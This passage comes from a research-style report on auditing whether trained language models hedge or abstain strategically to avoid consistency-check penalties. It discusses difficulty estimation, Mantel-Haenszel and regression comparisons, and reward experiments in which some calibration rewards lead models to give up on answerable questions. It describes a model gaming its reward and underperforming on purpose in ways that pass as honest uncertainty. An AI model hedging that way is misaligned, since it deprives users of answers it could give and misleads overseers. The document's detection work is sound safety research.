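p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

With error rates of 20%, independent models would both accept 4% of false claims. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 8.8%.

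The researchers tested 15 open-weight models on five datasets of true and false claims. After they adjusted for the models' tendency to say "yes", both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of false claims on average. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that a typical pair accepted were false.

Some of these shared errors can be detected without labels. If both models accept a claim and its opposite, both have made a mistake. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, they pass the negation check, just as two models that answer correctly would. Gorbett and colleagues prove that unlabelled answers can't distinguish these cases, since we could swap which claim is true without changing anything we observe. Adding more reference models can't solve this problem unless we assume something about how their errors are related. Choosing references trained for consistency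 would make it worse, because such models rarely contradict themselves when they are wrong.

Using models from different families did little to reduce joint acceptance of false claims. With one method of reading the models' internal activations, it reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, joint acceptance rose slightly.

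*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

An audit is most likely to go wrong when the audited model is better than the reference models. The audited model may recognize that a question is deceptively hard and hedge honestly, while the weaker models all give the same wrong answer. Their agreement makes the question look easy, so the hedge looks strategic.

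### Human forecasts and market prices

Human forecasts can provide evidence of difficulty that doesn't depend on other language models, provided the forecasters didn't consult one. An auditor can measure how much the forecasters disagree, or how close their average forecast or the market price is to 50%. These measure different things. Forecasters all give a fair coin toss 50%, so they don't disagree, but none of them can predict the result. If half the forecasters give an event 5% and the other half give it 95%, the average is also 50%, but some of them may know something useful.

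If a market price p is well calibrated, someone who commits to the likelier side will be wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller. That is one time in ten at a price of 10% and half the time at 50%, where a hedge is the right answer for anyone with no information beyond what the price reflects.

A model may have much less information than the market. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested the baseline models in its forecasting benchmark, ForecastBench, with and without the market price in the prompt. Dominus (2026) compared the results in *The Copier Line*, using the benchmark's Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define this index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

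Without the market price, the baseline models' median score was 51.5, barely better than always answering 50%. With it, the median was 68.1, still below the 70.9 they could have scored by copying the price. Many questions that looked easy from the price must therefore have been hard for models that hadn't seen it. An auditor who matched questions by price would need to know whether the audited model could look the price up.

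Markets also need questions that somebody can settle clearly, which are usually the ones that software can negate. An open-ended question such as "What will most slow the rise in women senators?" has no market price. An auditor can use prices to compare forecasts that trainers check in different ways, but not to match checkable questions with open-ended ones of similar difficulty.

### Labels that arrive later

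Some questions lack labels only until their outcomes are known. For these, an auditor can record the audited model's answers now and estimate difficulty later from the reference models' errors.

ForecastBench needs to adjust for difficulty because its forecasters answer different questions. According to Dominus, it does this in two ways. For market questions on its main leaderboard, it takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. The table applies this adjustment to a forecaster who answers 50% when the market price is 10%.

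| Outcome | Forecaster's squared error | Market's squared error | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event doesn't happen | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| The event happens | 0.25 | 0.81 | −0.56 |

Lower scores are better, so the hedge looks excellent if the unlikely event happens. If the market's 10% is correct, the average adjusted score is 0.9 × 0.24 − 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.16. That equals (0.5 − 0.1)², the expected penalty for answering 50% instead of 10%. Over many questions, the adjusted score therefore shows how much hedging away from the market worsens a forecaster's score. For a single question, the market's error mostly shows whether the outcome was a surprise, which is a poor guide to the forecast's difficulty.

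ForecastBench uses two-way fixed effects on a second leaderboard, for models that weren't shown the price. This method treats each score as the sum of one term for the forecaster and one for the question, and estimates the terms from everyone's scores. It is closer to what an auditor needs, because it measures difficulty by how well models did. But hedging can distort it too. If the reference models always answered 50%, they would score 0.25 on every question, and all the questions would look equally hard.

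In simulations by the Forecasting Research Institute, rankings based on the difficulty-adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the plain Brier score. On real data, Dominus found that when the market's squared error rose by one unit, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.67. Subtracting the market's full error therefore makes the average forecaster look too good on questions where the market's error was large.

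Auditors can get labels faster by asking about the recent past. FutureSearch gives its agents a frozen copy of the web from before each event, so it can grade a full set of forecasts within hours. This works only if the outcomes are more recent than the models' training data. FutureSearch points out that the method can't work for ten-year forecasts, because a current model would already know what happened during the decade. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve in or before 2028, and the Senate question will have no label until 2035.

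Open conjectures in mathematics can also be labeled later. If someone proves one and a program such as Lean verifies the proof, this settles both the conjecture and its negation without a human grader, though the formal statement has to match the question the model answered. The labeled conjectures are a biased sample, since those proved first are probably easier than the rest, so error rates on them would underestimate how hard the remaining ones are.

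### Extrapolating from labelled questions

When only some questions have labels, an auditor can use those questions to predict the difficulty of the rest. The auditor measures how often reference models err on the labelled questions, finds features that predict those errors, such as subject or disagreement between models, and applies the same relationship to the unlabelled questions. GLAD can do something similar in a single fit. Whitehill and colleagues describe how to hold the known answers fixed, which improves the estimates of the raters' abilities and, in turn, of question difficulty and the unknown answers.

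The relationship may not hold for new kinds of questions. Gorbett and colleagues trained classifiers to find the false claims among those that two models both accepted. The better version reached an AUROC of 0.82 on familiar datasets. When they trained it on four datasets and tested it on the fifth, the AUROC fell to about 0.65, and in 67 of 428 cases it did worse than chance. A simple score based on how confident the two readings were did better than the transferred classifiers, and it needed no labels for shared errors. An auditor should therefore test any such prediction on a whole subject or question format left out of the fit, since a random sample of held-out questions would be too similar to the rest.

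ForecastBench depends on extrapolation too. It compares current AI systems with expert forecasters who answered a different set of questions in 2024. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasting services, criticizes this comparison in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, although it calls ForecastBench's adjustment for question difficulty a serious attempt to account for the difference. Predicting the difficulty of a 2035 forecast from questions that resolve within months requires much more extrapolation, and nobody can test such a prediction yet.

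An auditor can avoid part of this problem by extrapolating the model's hedging instead of the questions' difficulty. If the model learned to hedge in response to the format of forecasting questions, it should also hedge on recently resolved questions in the same format, as long as it can't tell that they have resolved. The auditor can estimate how hard those questions are by testing reference models that also don't know the outcomes. The test could still miss hedging that the model learned only for distant dates. A model might learn this pattern because trainers often have labels for short-range forecasts, so training penalizes needless hedging on them, but have no labels for forecasts about 2035.

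## Comparing the two explanations on the same data

After estimating how hard each question is, an auditor also needs to score its exposure to consistency checks in order to compare hedging at equal difficulty. The auditor should settle on the exposure scores before looking at any hedges.

### Scoring exposure

A developer can calculate exposure from its training records. If training included 4,000 yes-or-no forecasts about politics and 3,000 of them went through a consistency check, the exposure for that kind of question is 0.75. The developer should also record the type of check, because a model that always answers 50% passes negation checks but fails some others.

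Outsiders rarely have these records, so they have to judge whether trainers could have built a check for a given question. An auditor could run Paleka and colleagues' pipeline for writing and verifying negations ten times on each question, then score the question by the share of negations that pass verification. The question about a female majority in the Senate in 2035 should score close to 1, and the open-ended question "What will most slow the rise in women senators?" should score close to 0. Paraphrases need a separate score, because even the open-ended question has valid paraphrases.

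The model that verifies negations may also reject vague questions, which are often hard. Some questions on which an honest model hedges most would then get low exposure scores, which could hide strategic hedging elsewhere, so a person should read a sample of the rejected pairs.

Education researchers have used past exams as a record of exposure. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* analyzes results on individual questions from mathematics and reading tests in three US states under the federal No Child Left Behind law. The tests predictably emphasized some skills in each state's standards and omitted others, and students did better on questions about the frequently tested skills. That fits teaching to the test, but those skills might also be easier. An auditor who compares hedging on checkable questions with hedging on other questions has the same problem, because the two groups might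 also differ in difficulty.

### Comparing within difficulty levels

When one group of students does worse than another on an exam question, the question may be biased, or the group may know less about the subject. Exam boards separate these possibilities by comparing students of equal ability. If the groups still differ, the question shows differential item functioning. *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure* (Holland and Thayer, 1986) discusses a method for such comparisons that combines a series of two-by-two tables into one estimate.

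An exam board uses the method to compare two groups of students on one question, at each level of ability. An auditor can use it to compare two groups of questions put to one model, at each level of difficulty, and count hedges instead of right answers. At difficulty level j, let the model hedge on Aⱼ checked questions and commit on Bⱼ, and hedge on Cⱼ unchecked questions and commit on Dⱼ. With Tⱼ questions in total at that level, the common odds ratio is

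Σ(AⱼDⱼ / Tⱼ) / Σ(BⱼCⱼ / Tⱼ).

A value of 1 means that exposure makes no difference to hedging when questions are equally difficult. The table applies this measure to two invented models that each answer 2,000 questions.

| Model | Difficulty | Hedges on checked questions | Hedges on unchecked questions | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Easy | 20 of 200 (10%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 1.0 |
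| Honest | Hard | 400 of 800 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 1.0 |
| Strategic | Easy | 60 of 200 (30%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 3.9 |
| Strategic | Hard | 480 of 800 (60%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 3.5 |

The honest model hedges at the same rate on checked and unchecked questions of the same difficulty. Its overall rates differ, at 42% for checked questions and 18% for unchecked ones, because most of the checked questions are hard and most of the unchecked ones are easy. Both sums in the formula for the common odds ratio come to 14.4 + 40 = 54.4, so the ratio is exactly 1.

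For the strategic model, the sums are 43.2 + 67.2 = 110.4 and 11.2 + 19.2 = 30.4, so the common odds ratio is about 3.6. Its overall rates are 54% and 14%, which give an unadjusted odds ratio of 7.2, so the raw comparison exaggerates the effect even for a model that does hedge strategically.

An outside auditor's exposure score would make the effect look smaller. Suppose trainers checked only half of the questions that the auditor counts as checked, and the model could tell which half. Its hedging rates in the "checked" column would fall to 20% on easy questions and 45% on hard ones, and the common odds ratio would fall to about 2.0. A weak result from an outside audit is therefore poor evidence that a company's model doesn't hedge strategically.

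Exam boards also have conventions for how large a difference must be to matter. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* (Henninger, Debelak and Strobl, 2022) describes the one used by the Educational Testing Service, a US testing organization. The scheme multiplies the logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35, then classes sizes up to 1 as negligible and sizes of 1.5 or more as large if they are also significantly greater than 1. These limits correspond to odds ratios of about 1.5 and 1.9. They were chosen for exams, so an auditor needn't adopt them, but it is useful to judge size separately from significance. In simulations by Henninger and colleagues, the chance that a significance test flagged the same small-to-medium difference ranged from 18% to 98%, depending on how many people took the test.

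A rough 95% confidence interval for the strategic model's odds ratio is 2.8 to 4.7, assuming the 2,000 questions are independent. If the set includes negations and rewordings of the same base questions, it contains less information and the true interval is wider.

The method also depends on a matching measure that is free of the bias being tested. Exam boards usually match students by total score, which biased questions can distort. Henninger and colleagues therefore recommend a purification step, in which the board removes suspect questions from the total and repeats the test. Similarly, an auditor could test the reference models used to estimate difficulty, drop any that show an exposure effect, and estimate difficulty again. This would fail if most of the reference models had also learned to hedge according to exposure.

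Two difficulty levels are also too few for a real audit. Suppose the "hard" level mixes questions on which an honest model hedges 40% of the time with harder ones on which it hedges 60% of the time. If the harder kind makes up three-quarters of the checked questions but only a quarter of the unchecked ones, the model hedges on 55% of the checked questions and 45% of the unchecked ones. The odds ratio is then 1.5 even though the model does no strategic hedging. Using ten levels would reduce the possible error, but each level would contain fewer questions.

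### Letting the effect vary with difficulty

A regression avoids cutting difficulty into levels and can use exposure scores between 0 and 1. With D for difficulty and E for exposure, a suitable equation is

log odds of a hedge = β₀ + β₁D + β₂E + β₃(E × D).

The last term lets the effect of exposure differ between easy and hard questions. If the model hedges honestly, β₂ and β₃ are both zero. For the strategic model in the table, coding easy questions as 0 and hard ones as 1 gives β₂ = 1.35 and β₃ = −0.10. Exposure multiplies the odds of a hedge by e^1.35, or about 3.9, on easy questions and by e^1.25, or about 3.5, on hard ones.

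Researchers fit such equations in steps. *Exploring differential item functioning in the SF-36*, a study of a health questionnaire, starts with the matching score alone, then adds each patient's group, then the product of the two. A single test compares the last equation with the first, so it can detect a constant group difference, one that changes with the matching score, or both.

The common odds ratio can miss an effect that changes direction between easy and hard questions. Trainers might have labels for the easy checked questions and penalize needless hedging on them, while hedging still increases reward on the hard ones. If exposure halved the odds of a hedge on easy questions and doubled them on hard ones, these effects could largely cancel out in a pooled estimate. The regression would have a negative β₂ and a positive β₃.

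The value of β₃ helps describe strategic hedging, but an auditor shouldn't read much into a small one, because its sign can depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or odds. In the table, exposure raises the hedging rate by 20 percentage points on easy questions and 30 points on hard ones, but measured in odds, the effect is slightly smaller on hard questions.

A regression cannot separate exposure from question format if the two always go together. If every yes-or-no question in the data is checkable and every open-ended one is not, β₂ will also include any tendency to abstain on yes-or-no questions, which Ling and colleagues found can be strong. To separate the two, the auditor needs some yes-or-no questions that trainers are unlikely to have checked.

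*Confounding in Studies on Metacognition*, a paper on how well people judge their own performance, warns that controlling for a variable just because it correlates with the outcome may introduce bias instead of removing it. Its main example is controlling for people's performance on the task. This is another reason not to control for the audited model's own accuracy or stated confidence after training.

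### How imprecise difficulty creates a false effect

Even a well-chosen control fails if the auditor measures it badly. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates this with simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths over 120 summer days. Both rise in hot weather, and they correlate at 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. But controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt only reduces it to 0.33, because the ratings are a noisy measure of temperature. When the simulation was repeated 10,000 times, the false relationship appeared 92% of the time.

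In an audit, difficulty takes the place of temperature. The size of the false effect of exposure follows from the standard formula for a regression with two predictors. Suppose that all quantities are standardized and that hedging depends on true difficulty, with an effect of b, but not on exposure. Let r be the correlation between exposure and true difficulty, and let q be the reliability of the difficulty estimate, meaning the share of its variance that reflects true difficulty rather than random error.

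Exposure then correlates with hedging at br. The difficulty estimate correlates with hedging at b√q and with exposure at r√q. The regression gives exposure a coefficient of

[br − (b√q)(r√q)] / [1 − (r√q)²] = br(1 − q) / (1 − qr²).

The true coefficient is zero. The table shows what the auditor would find instead when b and r are both 0.5.

| Reliability of the difficulty estimate (q) | False effect of exposure |
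|---|---|
| 0 (no information) | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 1 (perfect) | 0 |

With a reliability of 0.6, controlling for difficulty removes only about half of the misleading association. (The formula treats hedging as a matter of degree, so it is an approximation when each answer is simply a hedge or not.)

Collecting more questions makes a false conclusion more likely. With about 275 questions, an effect of 0.12 reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and with 2,000 it is more than five standard errors from zero. Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations for typical studies show the same pattern. With 3,000 participants, correlations of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.4, researchers would find a false effect 48% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 30,000 participants and correlations of only 0.2, they would find one 76% of the time.

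They also find that false positives are most common when reliability is moderate, typically between 0.3 and 0.7. They attribute the decline at low reliability to all the observed relationships becoming too weak to detect, which happens when the predictor of interest is as noisy as the control. But a developer with training records knows exposure precisely, so the false effect of exposure keeps growing as the difficulty estimate gets worse. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that a very poor difficulty estimate makes a false positive less likely.

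The proposed remedy is to include measurement error in the statistical model. When researchers can't estimate a measure's reliability, they can repeat the analysis with a range of assumed values. In one such analysis, of self-reported drug use, two overlapping measures of emotional instability each made a significant contribution only if their reliability was at least 0.5.

An auditor can use the same idea to calculate a break-even reliability, below which a positive exposure effect would disappear. This is the product of estimated difficulty's correlations with hedging and with exposure, divided by the correlation between hedging and exposure. In the example it is 0.387 × 0.387 / 0.25 = 0.6, which equals the difficulty estimate's actual reliability, so the whole effect could be false. If hedging and exposure had correlated at 0.35 instead, the break-even value would be 0.43, and the auditor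 could argue that some effect remains as long as the estimate's reliability was clearly higher than that.

That reliability is hard to establish because q has to reflect how well the estimate matches difficulty for the audited model. Close agreement between different sets of reference models isn't enough, since the audited model may have different strengths.

If checkable questions are easier than the rest, r is negative, and an imprecise difficulty estimate hides strategic hedging instead of creating a false sign of it. The formula covers only random errors, so no assumption about q will correct the bias from an estimate that makes every yes-or-no question look too easy.

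### Contrasts within one question

An auditor can avoid estimating difficulty by putting the same question to the model in two versions, one in a format that trainers check and one in a format they don't. The Senate question could appear once with a resolution date and a request for a probability, and once as a casual query from a user. Suppose that

log odds of a hedge = dᵢ + aₖ,

where dᵢ covers everything about question i that affects hedging, including its difficulty, and aₖ is the effect of version k. Subtracting one version from the other leaves only the difference between the two a terms.

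Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, use this algebra to study accuracy rather than hedging. They asked roughly 80 models about local culture in 13 places, in the local language and in English, and modeled the log odds of a right answer as ability minus difficulty. They assume each question is equally difficult in both languages, so difficulty cancels when the two are compared.

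The models were also better at English in general. On questions that needed no local knowledge, their estimated ability averaged 0.79 lower in the local language, and no combination of model and language showed the opposite. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtracted this general gap from the gap on cultural questions. After this, the local language had an advantage in 98% of combinations, many of which had shown no advantage before.

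An audit needs the same second subtraction, because a formal request for a probability might produce more hedges from any model. An auditor can ask the model 1,000 questions in both formats and ignore those on which it hedges both times or neither time. Among the rest, the number it hedges on only in the checked format, divided by the number it hedges on only in the casual format, estimates the odds ratio between formats, whatever the difficulty of each question. If those numbers are 240 and 80, the ratio is 3. If they are 120 and 80 for a copy saved before consistency training, its ratio is 1.5. In this example, the change of format alone multiplies the odds of a hedge by 1.5, and consistency training doubles that multiplier.

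The cancellation works only if changing the version does not change each question's difficulty. Zhang and colleagues assume this of translation, although translation can change how hard a question is. A shift that affects all questions equally does no harm because it becomes part of the version's effect, but shifts that vary between questions do not cancel. An auditor can limit these by keeping the question's wording identical and changing only the text around it. Even dropping the resolution date may be too large a change, because it can alter the right answer.

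Auditors with training records can also compare forecasts that trainers checked mainly by negation with forecasts that they checked mainly with Cond. Strategic hedges should be more common in the first group. All the forecasts answer yes-or-no questions with a resolution date, so a general habit of abstaining on such questions can't explain a difference between the groups. The questions in the two groups must still be equally difficult, and the comparison won't detect a model that uses the coin-toss strategy.

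### The school precedent

A well-documented comparison between a test that carries rewards and one that doesn't comes from Texas schools. In the 1990s, students there had to pass a state exam to graduate, and the scores also affected evaluations of teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared results on that exam with results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test with no consequences for schools.

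Between 1994 and 1998, fourth-grade reading scores on the state exam rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations, depending on the racial or ethnic group. Scores on the national test rose by 0.13 standard deviations for white students and 0.15 for students of color, and scores had also risen across the country. The gap between white and Black students shrank substantially on the state exam but widened slightly on the national test.

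Klein and colleagues gave about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools three tests besides the state exam. School averages on those three tests correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.88, but with state exam averages at only −0.07 to 0.21. The researchers were reluctant to generalize from 20 schools, but recommended periodic "audit testing" with outside exams.

Narrow preparation for the state exam is a plausible cause, but Klein and colleagues say they don't know the actual cause. The two tests may have covered different skills, and cheating and holding weaker students back a grade could also have raised scores. Some of the improvement was real. Fourth-grade mathematics scores on the national test rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations over a similar period, well above the national trend, though scores on the state exam rose even more.

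For a model trained on consistency, the equivalent of an audit test is a check or format that training never rewarded. Paleka and colleagues saw a comparable gap without any training. When they adjusted a forecaster's answers to satisfy some checks, its consistency on others did not reliably improve. The Texas results suggest that an auditor should expect consistency training to make a model more reliable in some respects and also to raise its scores by other means.

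### Randomizing which questions trainers check

A developer can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random which kinds of question go through consistency checks. It might divide its training questions into 40 types, such as election forecasts, sports forecasts and contract law questions, and check 20 of them. The checked and unchecked types should then be similar, on average, in difficulty, format and topic. If the model hedges more on new questions of the checked types, the checks are the likely cause.

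Chance differences between types can still be large, so the developer should pair similar types before assigning them, and record how often the model hedged on each before training. The experiment's units are the types, not the individual questions. With 50 test questions for each of 40 types and a correlation of 0.1 between hedges within a type, the 2,000 questions are only as informative as about 340 independent ones. An experiment with very few types would be almost useless. With three checked and three unchecked types, there are only 20 possible assignments, so even a perfect separation would occur by chance one time in 20. With four of each, there are 70 assignments, so it would occur one time in 70.

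Assigning individual questions at random may leave no visible clustering, even though it provides thousands of units and balances difficulty more closely. Suppose trainers check a random half of all election forecasts. Nothing in a new forecast indicates which half it would fall into, so the model can only respond to the average exposure of 0.5. With the violation rate of 40% and the penalty weight of 1 used earlier, the expected penalty for committing is 0.2 on every hard election forecast. Hedging loses only 0.1, so it is the better choice on all of them. The model therefore hedges equally on both halves, and the comparison gives an odds ratio of 1 even though every extra hedge is strategic.

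When trainers check whole types, the model can learn the difference. The expected penalty on hard questions is 0.4 for the checked types and zero for the others, so hedging pays only on the checked ones. (A model might also memorize individual training questions and hedge on those. This could produce some clustering within the training set, but it wouldn't carry over to new questions.)

Habits can still spread between similar question types. Kordi and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how this might work. They sorted a dataset by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one tenth of it at a time, and tested them on the other tenths. Training helped most on questions of similar difficulty, helped less as the difficulty gap grew, and sometimes made a model worse when the gap was large. The study measured accuracy, so hedging may spread differently. But if hedging spreads in the same way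 from elections to other political forecasts, a comparison between those types will underestimate the effect of the checks.

Training a copy of the model on the same questions without consistency checks would show whether hedging has spread from checked question types to unchecked ones. If the main model hedges on 30% of the questions in the unchecked types and the copy hedges on 15%, the habit has probably spread. The comparison would also detect strategic hedging when checks are assigned question by question, because a model that hedges strategically would hedge more than the copy on both the checked and unchecked halves.

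### What an exposure effect leaves open

Even a well-run randomized experiment shows only that the checks caused extra hedging, which they may have done by teaching the model where it is unreliable. For example, a model might often give 80% to an election result and 50% to its opposite. Repeated penalties on its political forecasts could teach it that they are poor, and it might then hedge because its chance of being right really is low. Those hedges would be honest, even though they would cluster on checked questions and would not appear without the checks.

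Labelled questions can help separate this from strategic hedging, because the auditor can check whether the new hedges replaced right or wrong answers. The auditor requires the copy saved before consistency training to answer every question. Suppose the copy gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and the trained model hedges on 200 of the 1,000.

| What the 200 hedges replaced | Accuracy of the replaced answers | Copy's accuracy on the other 800 questions |
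|---|---|---|
| 110 right answers, 90 wrong | 55% | 86% |
| 160 right answers, 40 wrong | 80% | 80% |

In the first row, the replaced answers were little better than guesses, so the model has learned to hedge where it knew least. In the second, they were as accurate as the rest, and hedging replaced 160 right answers and 40 wrong ones. If a right answer scores one point, a wrong answer loses one and a hedge scores zero, hedging lowers the total score by 120. On yes-or-no questions, honest hedges can replace about as many right answers as wrong ones, because guessing is right half the time. On open-ended questions, guesses are rarely right, so honest hedges should replace mostly wrong answers.

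If the hedges replaced mostly right answers, the model has not learned where it is unreliable, or has learned it badly. But if they replaced poor answers, the hedging could still be strategic. Consistency penalties apply to questions that the model answers inconsistently, and at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. A model that hedges only to avoid those penalties would therefore also give up many wrong answers.

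Pairs in which the copy got the original question right and its negation wrong can help distinguish the two explanations. A model that has learned that it misreads negations should hedge on the negated question and keep its right answer to the original. If it answers 50% to both, it has given up a right answer that misreading negations gave it no reason to doubt. The hedging could still be honest if the model has learned only that its answers to such pairs conflict, not which one is wrong.

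Hedging on unchecked questions provides further evidence. A model that has learned that its election forecasts are poor should also hedge on them in casual conversation, while a model that has learned to satisfy the checks may hedge only in the format that trainers used. Neither prediction is certain, since a model may recognize its limits only in one format, and a strategic habit can spread to other formats. The evidence for strategic hedging would be clearest if the model hedged on checked questions that its earlier copy usually got right and committed to answers on unchecked questions that the copy usually got wrong.

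## What training experiments show about rewards and giving up

A developer can measure how a reward affects hedging by training copies of one model under different rewards and comparing how often they answer. Tan and colleagues did this with rewards for accuracy and stated confidence. Their results show how a reward can lead a model to give up on questions it could have answered, and that this behavior can look like honest hedging. They used labels and no consistency checks, so their results can't show whether hedging follows exposure to those checks.

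### A reward under which giving up pays

In these experiments, a model answers each question and states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. One of the rewards, Brier-1, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared error of the confidence. If c is the confidence as a fraction, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proposed this reward to train for accuracy and calibration together. Brier-2 subtracts the squared error twice.

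Suppose the model has a probability p of being right and honestly reports it. Its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p² under Brier-1, and

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1) under Brier-2.

A model can instead give an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as "Unknown", and state a confidence of zero. Because that confidence is accurate, the model receives no penalty and earns 0 under either reward.

| Chance of being right | Honest attempt, Brier-1 | Honest attempt, Brier-2 | Giving up, either reward |
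|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0 |

Under Brier-1, trying is better than giving up if the model has any chance of success. Under Brier-2, giving up is better when that chance is below 50%. More generally, if the reward subtracts k times the squared error, giving up is better when the chance of success is below 1 − 1/k, so a weight of 4 would raise the threshold to 75%. This threshold works like the abstention threshold that Kalai and colleagues recommend stating openly, except that a developer could set it by accident when choosing how much weight to give calibration.

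The problem can be spotted before training by comparing the rewards for right and wrong answers at the lowest confidence. At zero confidence, Brier-2 gives a right answer −1 and a wrong answer 0, so a model with no confidence does better by being wrong. Tan and colleagues prove that, among rewards that make honest confidence the best policy, the incentive to give up disappears exactly when a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. Log-1, a reward based on the logarithmic score, fails this test more badly than Brier-2, and under it giving up is the better strategy whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

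### Giving up that follows difficulty

The clearest results come from HotpotQA-Modified, a set of questions that require facts from two of the ten passages supplied. For each question, Tan and colleagues removed two passages at random. Questions that lost two irrelevant passages counted as easy, those that lost one relevant and one irrelevant passage as medium, and those that lost both relevant passages as hard. Because the removal was random, the three groups should otherwise be alike. An auditor needs a measure of difficulty that, like this one, doesn't depend on any model's answers.

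The table shows how often Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, answered correctly after training under each reward.

| Reward | Giving up pays below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Never | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Brier-1 | Never | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Brier-2 | 50% | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Log-1 | 65% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

Training with Brier-2 led the model to give about 16% fewer right answers on easy questions, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones than training for correctness alone. The loss was far larger with Log-1, which has the higher threshold. When Tan and colleagues reduced the weight on the logarithmic score to about 0.19, the model no longer gained by giving up at any confidence it could state, and accuracy returned to the correctness-only level.

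The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B on the same questions and also had a second language model count its abstentions, because a fall in accuracy could have other causes.

| Reward | Abstentions, easy | Abstentions, medium | Abstentions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.8% | 12% | 27% |
| Correctness only | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |
| Brier-1 | 0.8% | 12% | 25% |
| Brier-2 | 3% | 32% | 53% |
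| Log-1 | 7% | 45% | 66% |

Taken alone, the Brier-2 row fits what honest hedging predicts, since the model almost always answers easy questions and abstains on about half of the hard ones. The model also learned to abstain mainly where it knew less. Over all three levels, it abstained on 26 percentage points more questions than the correctness-only model and got 7 points fewer right. If nothing else differed between the two models, about a quarter of the answers it gave up would have been right, compared with 45% of the answers that the correctness-only model attempted.

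The reward's effect is obvious only when the model is compared with another. Relative to Brier-1, Brier-2 raised the odds of abstaining by a factor of 4.4 on easy questions, 3.5 on medium ones and 3.3 on hard ones. These factors are similar, and the model still abstained more on harder questions.

Whether this hedging is dishonest is debatable. The model abstains when its chance of being right is low, which fits the definition of honest hedging, and a developer might want that behavior. But the reward determined how low that chance had to be, and a user who would want an answer given with 40% confidence no longer gets one. Under the hedging rule, a consistency penalty could produce the same pattern, so an auditor can't treat hedging that increases with difficulty as proof of honesty.

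Standard calibration scores don't reveal this problem either, since they improved as the models gave up more. On HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen 2.5 3B's overall accuracy was 42% under Brier-1, 29% under Brier-2 and 10% under Log-1. Its Brier score improved from 0.20 to 0.12 to 0.04, and the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.75 to 0.89 to 0.97. Choosing among these models by calibration alone would therefore favor the one that answers least. A non-answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated and easy to tell apart from a right answer.

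### Why the effect differed between datasets

Training with Brier-2 nearly eliminated correct answers on the DeepMath mathematics problems but made almost no difference on BigMath. On DeepMath, Qwen 2.5 3B solved fewer than one problem in a thousand at every difficulty. It had solved 42% after training for correctness alone. On BigMath, it solved 95% of the easy problems, 75% of the medium ones and 32% of the hard ones, all within half a percentage point of its results after correctness-only training.

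The published scores suggest an explanation. A model's average Brier-2 reward equals its accuracy minus twice its Brier score. The Brier-1 model had no incentive to give up, so we can use its scores to estimate the average reward a reasonably calibrated model would get under Brier-2 if it kept trying.

| Dataset | Estimated reward for trying | Reward for always giving up | Reward the Brier-2 model earned |
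|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 0.36 | 0 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA (all relevant passages kept) | 0.18 | 0 | 0.19 |
| HotpotQA-Modified | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |
| DeepMath | −0.04 | 0 | 0.00 |

The model kept trying when trying clearly gained reward, gave up selectively when trying gained roughly as much reward as it lost, and gave up altogether when trying lost reward overall. Four datasets and one model can't establish a general rule, but this pattern is what we would expect if training responds to the average reward.

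The model didn't follow its incentives exactly. It gave up even on the easiest third of DeepMath, where an honest attempt would have earned an average reward of about 0.06. On the hardest third of BigMath, it kept trying and earned about −0.10 per problem, when giving up on all of them would have earned 0. It could have told many of the hard problems from the easy ones, since its average confidence was 46% on the hard problems and 88% on the easy ones. Training can therefore miss a way to hedge that would increase reward, or make the model hedge so broadly that it loses reward on some questions. The hedging rule for consistency checks is likely to be just as approximate.

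A stronger model may also avoid the collapse. Qwen 3 4B still solved 69% of the DeepMath problems after training with Brier-2, although formatting failures make its results on that dataset hard to compare across rewards.

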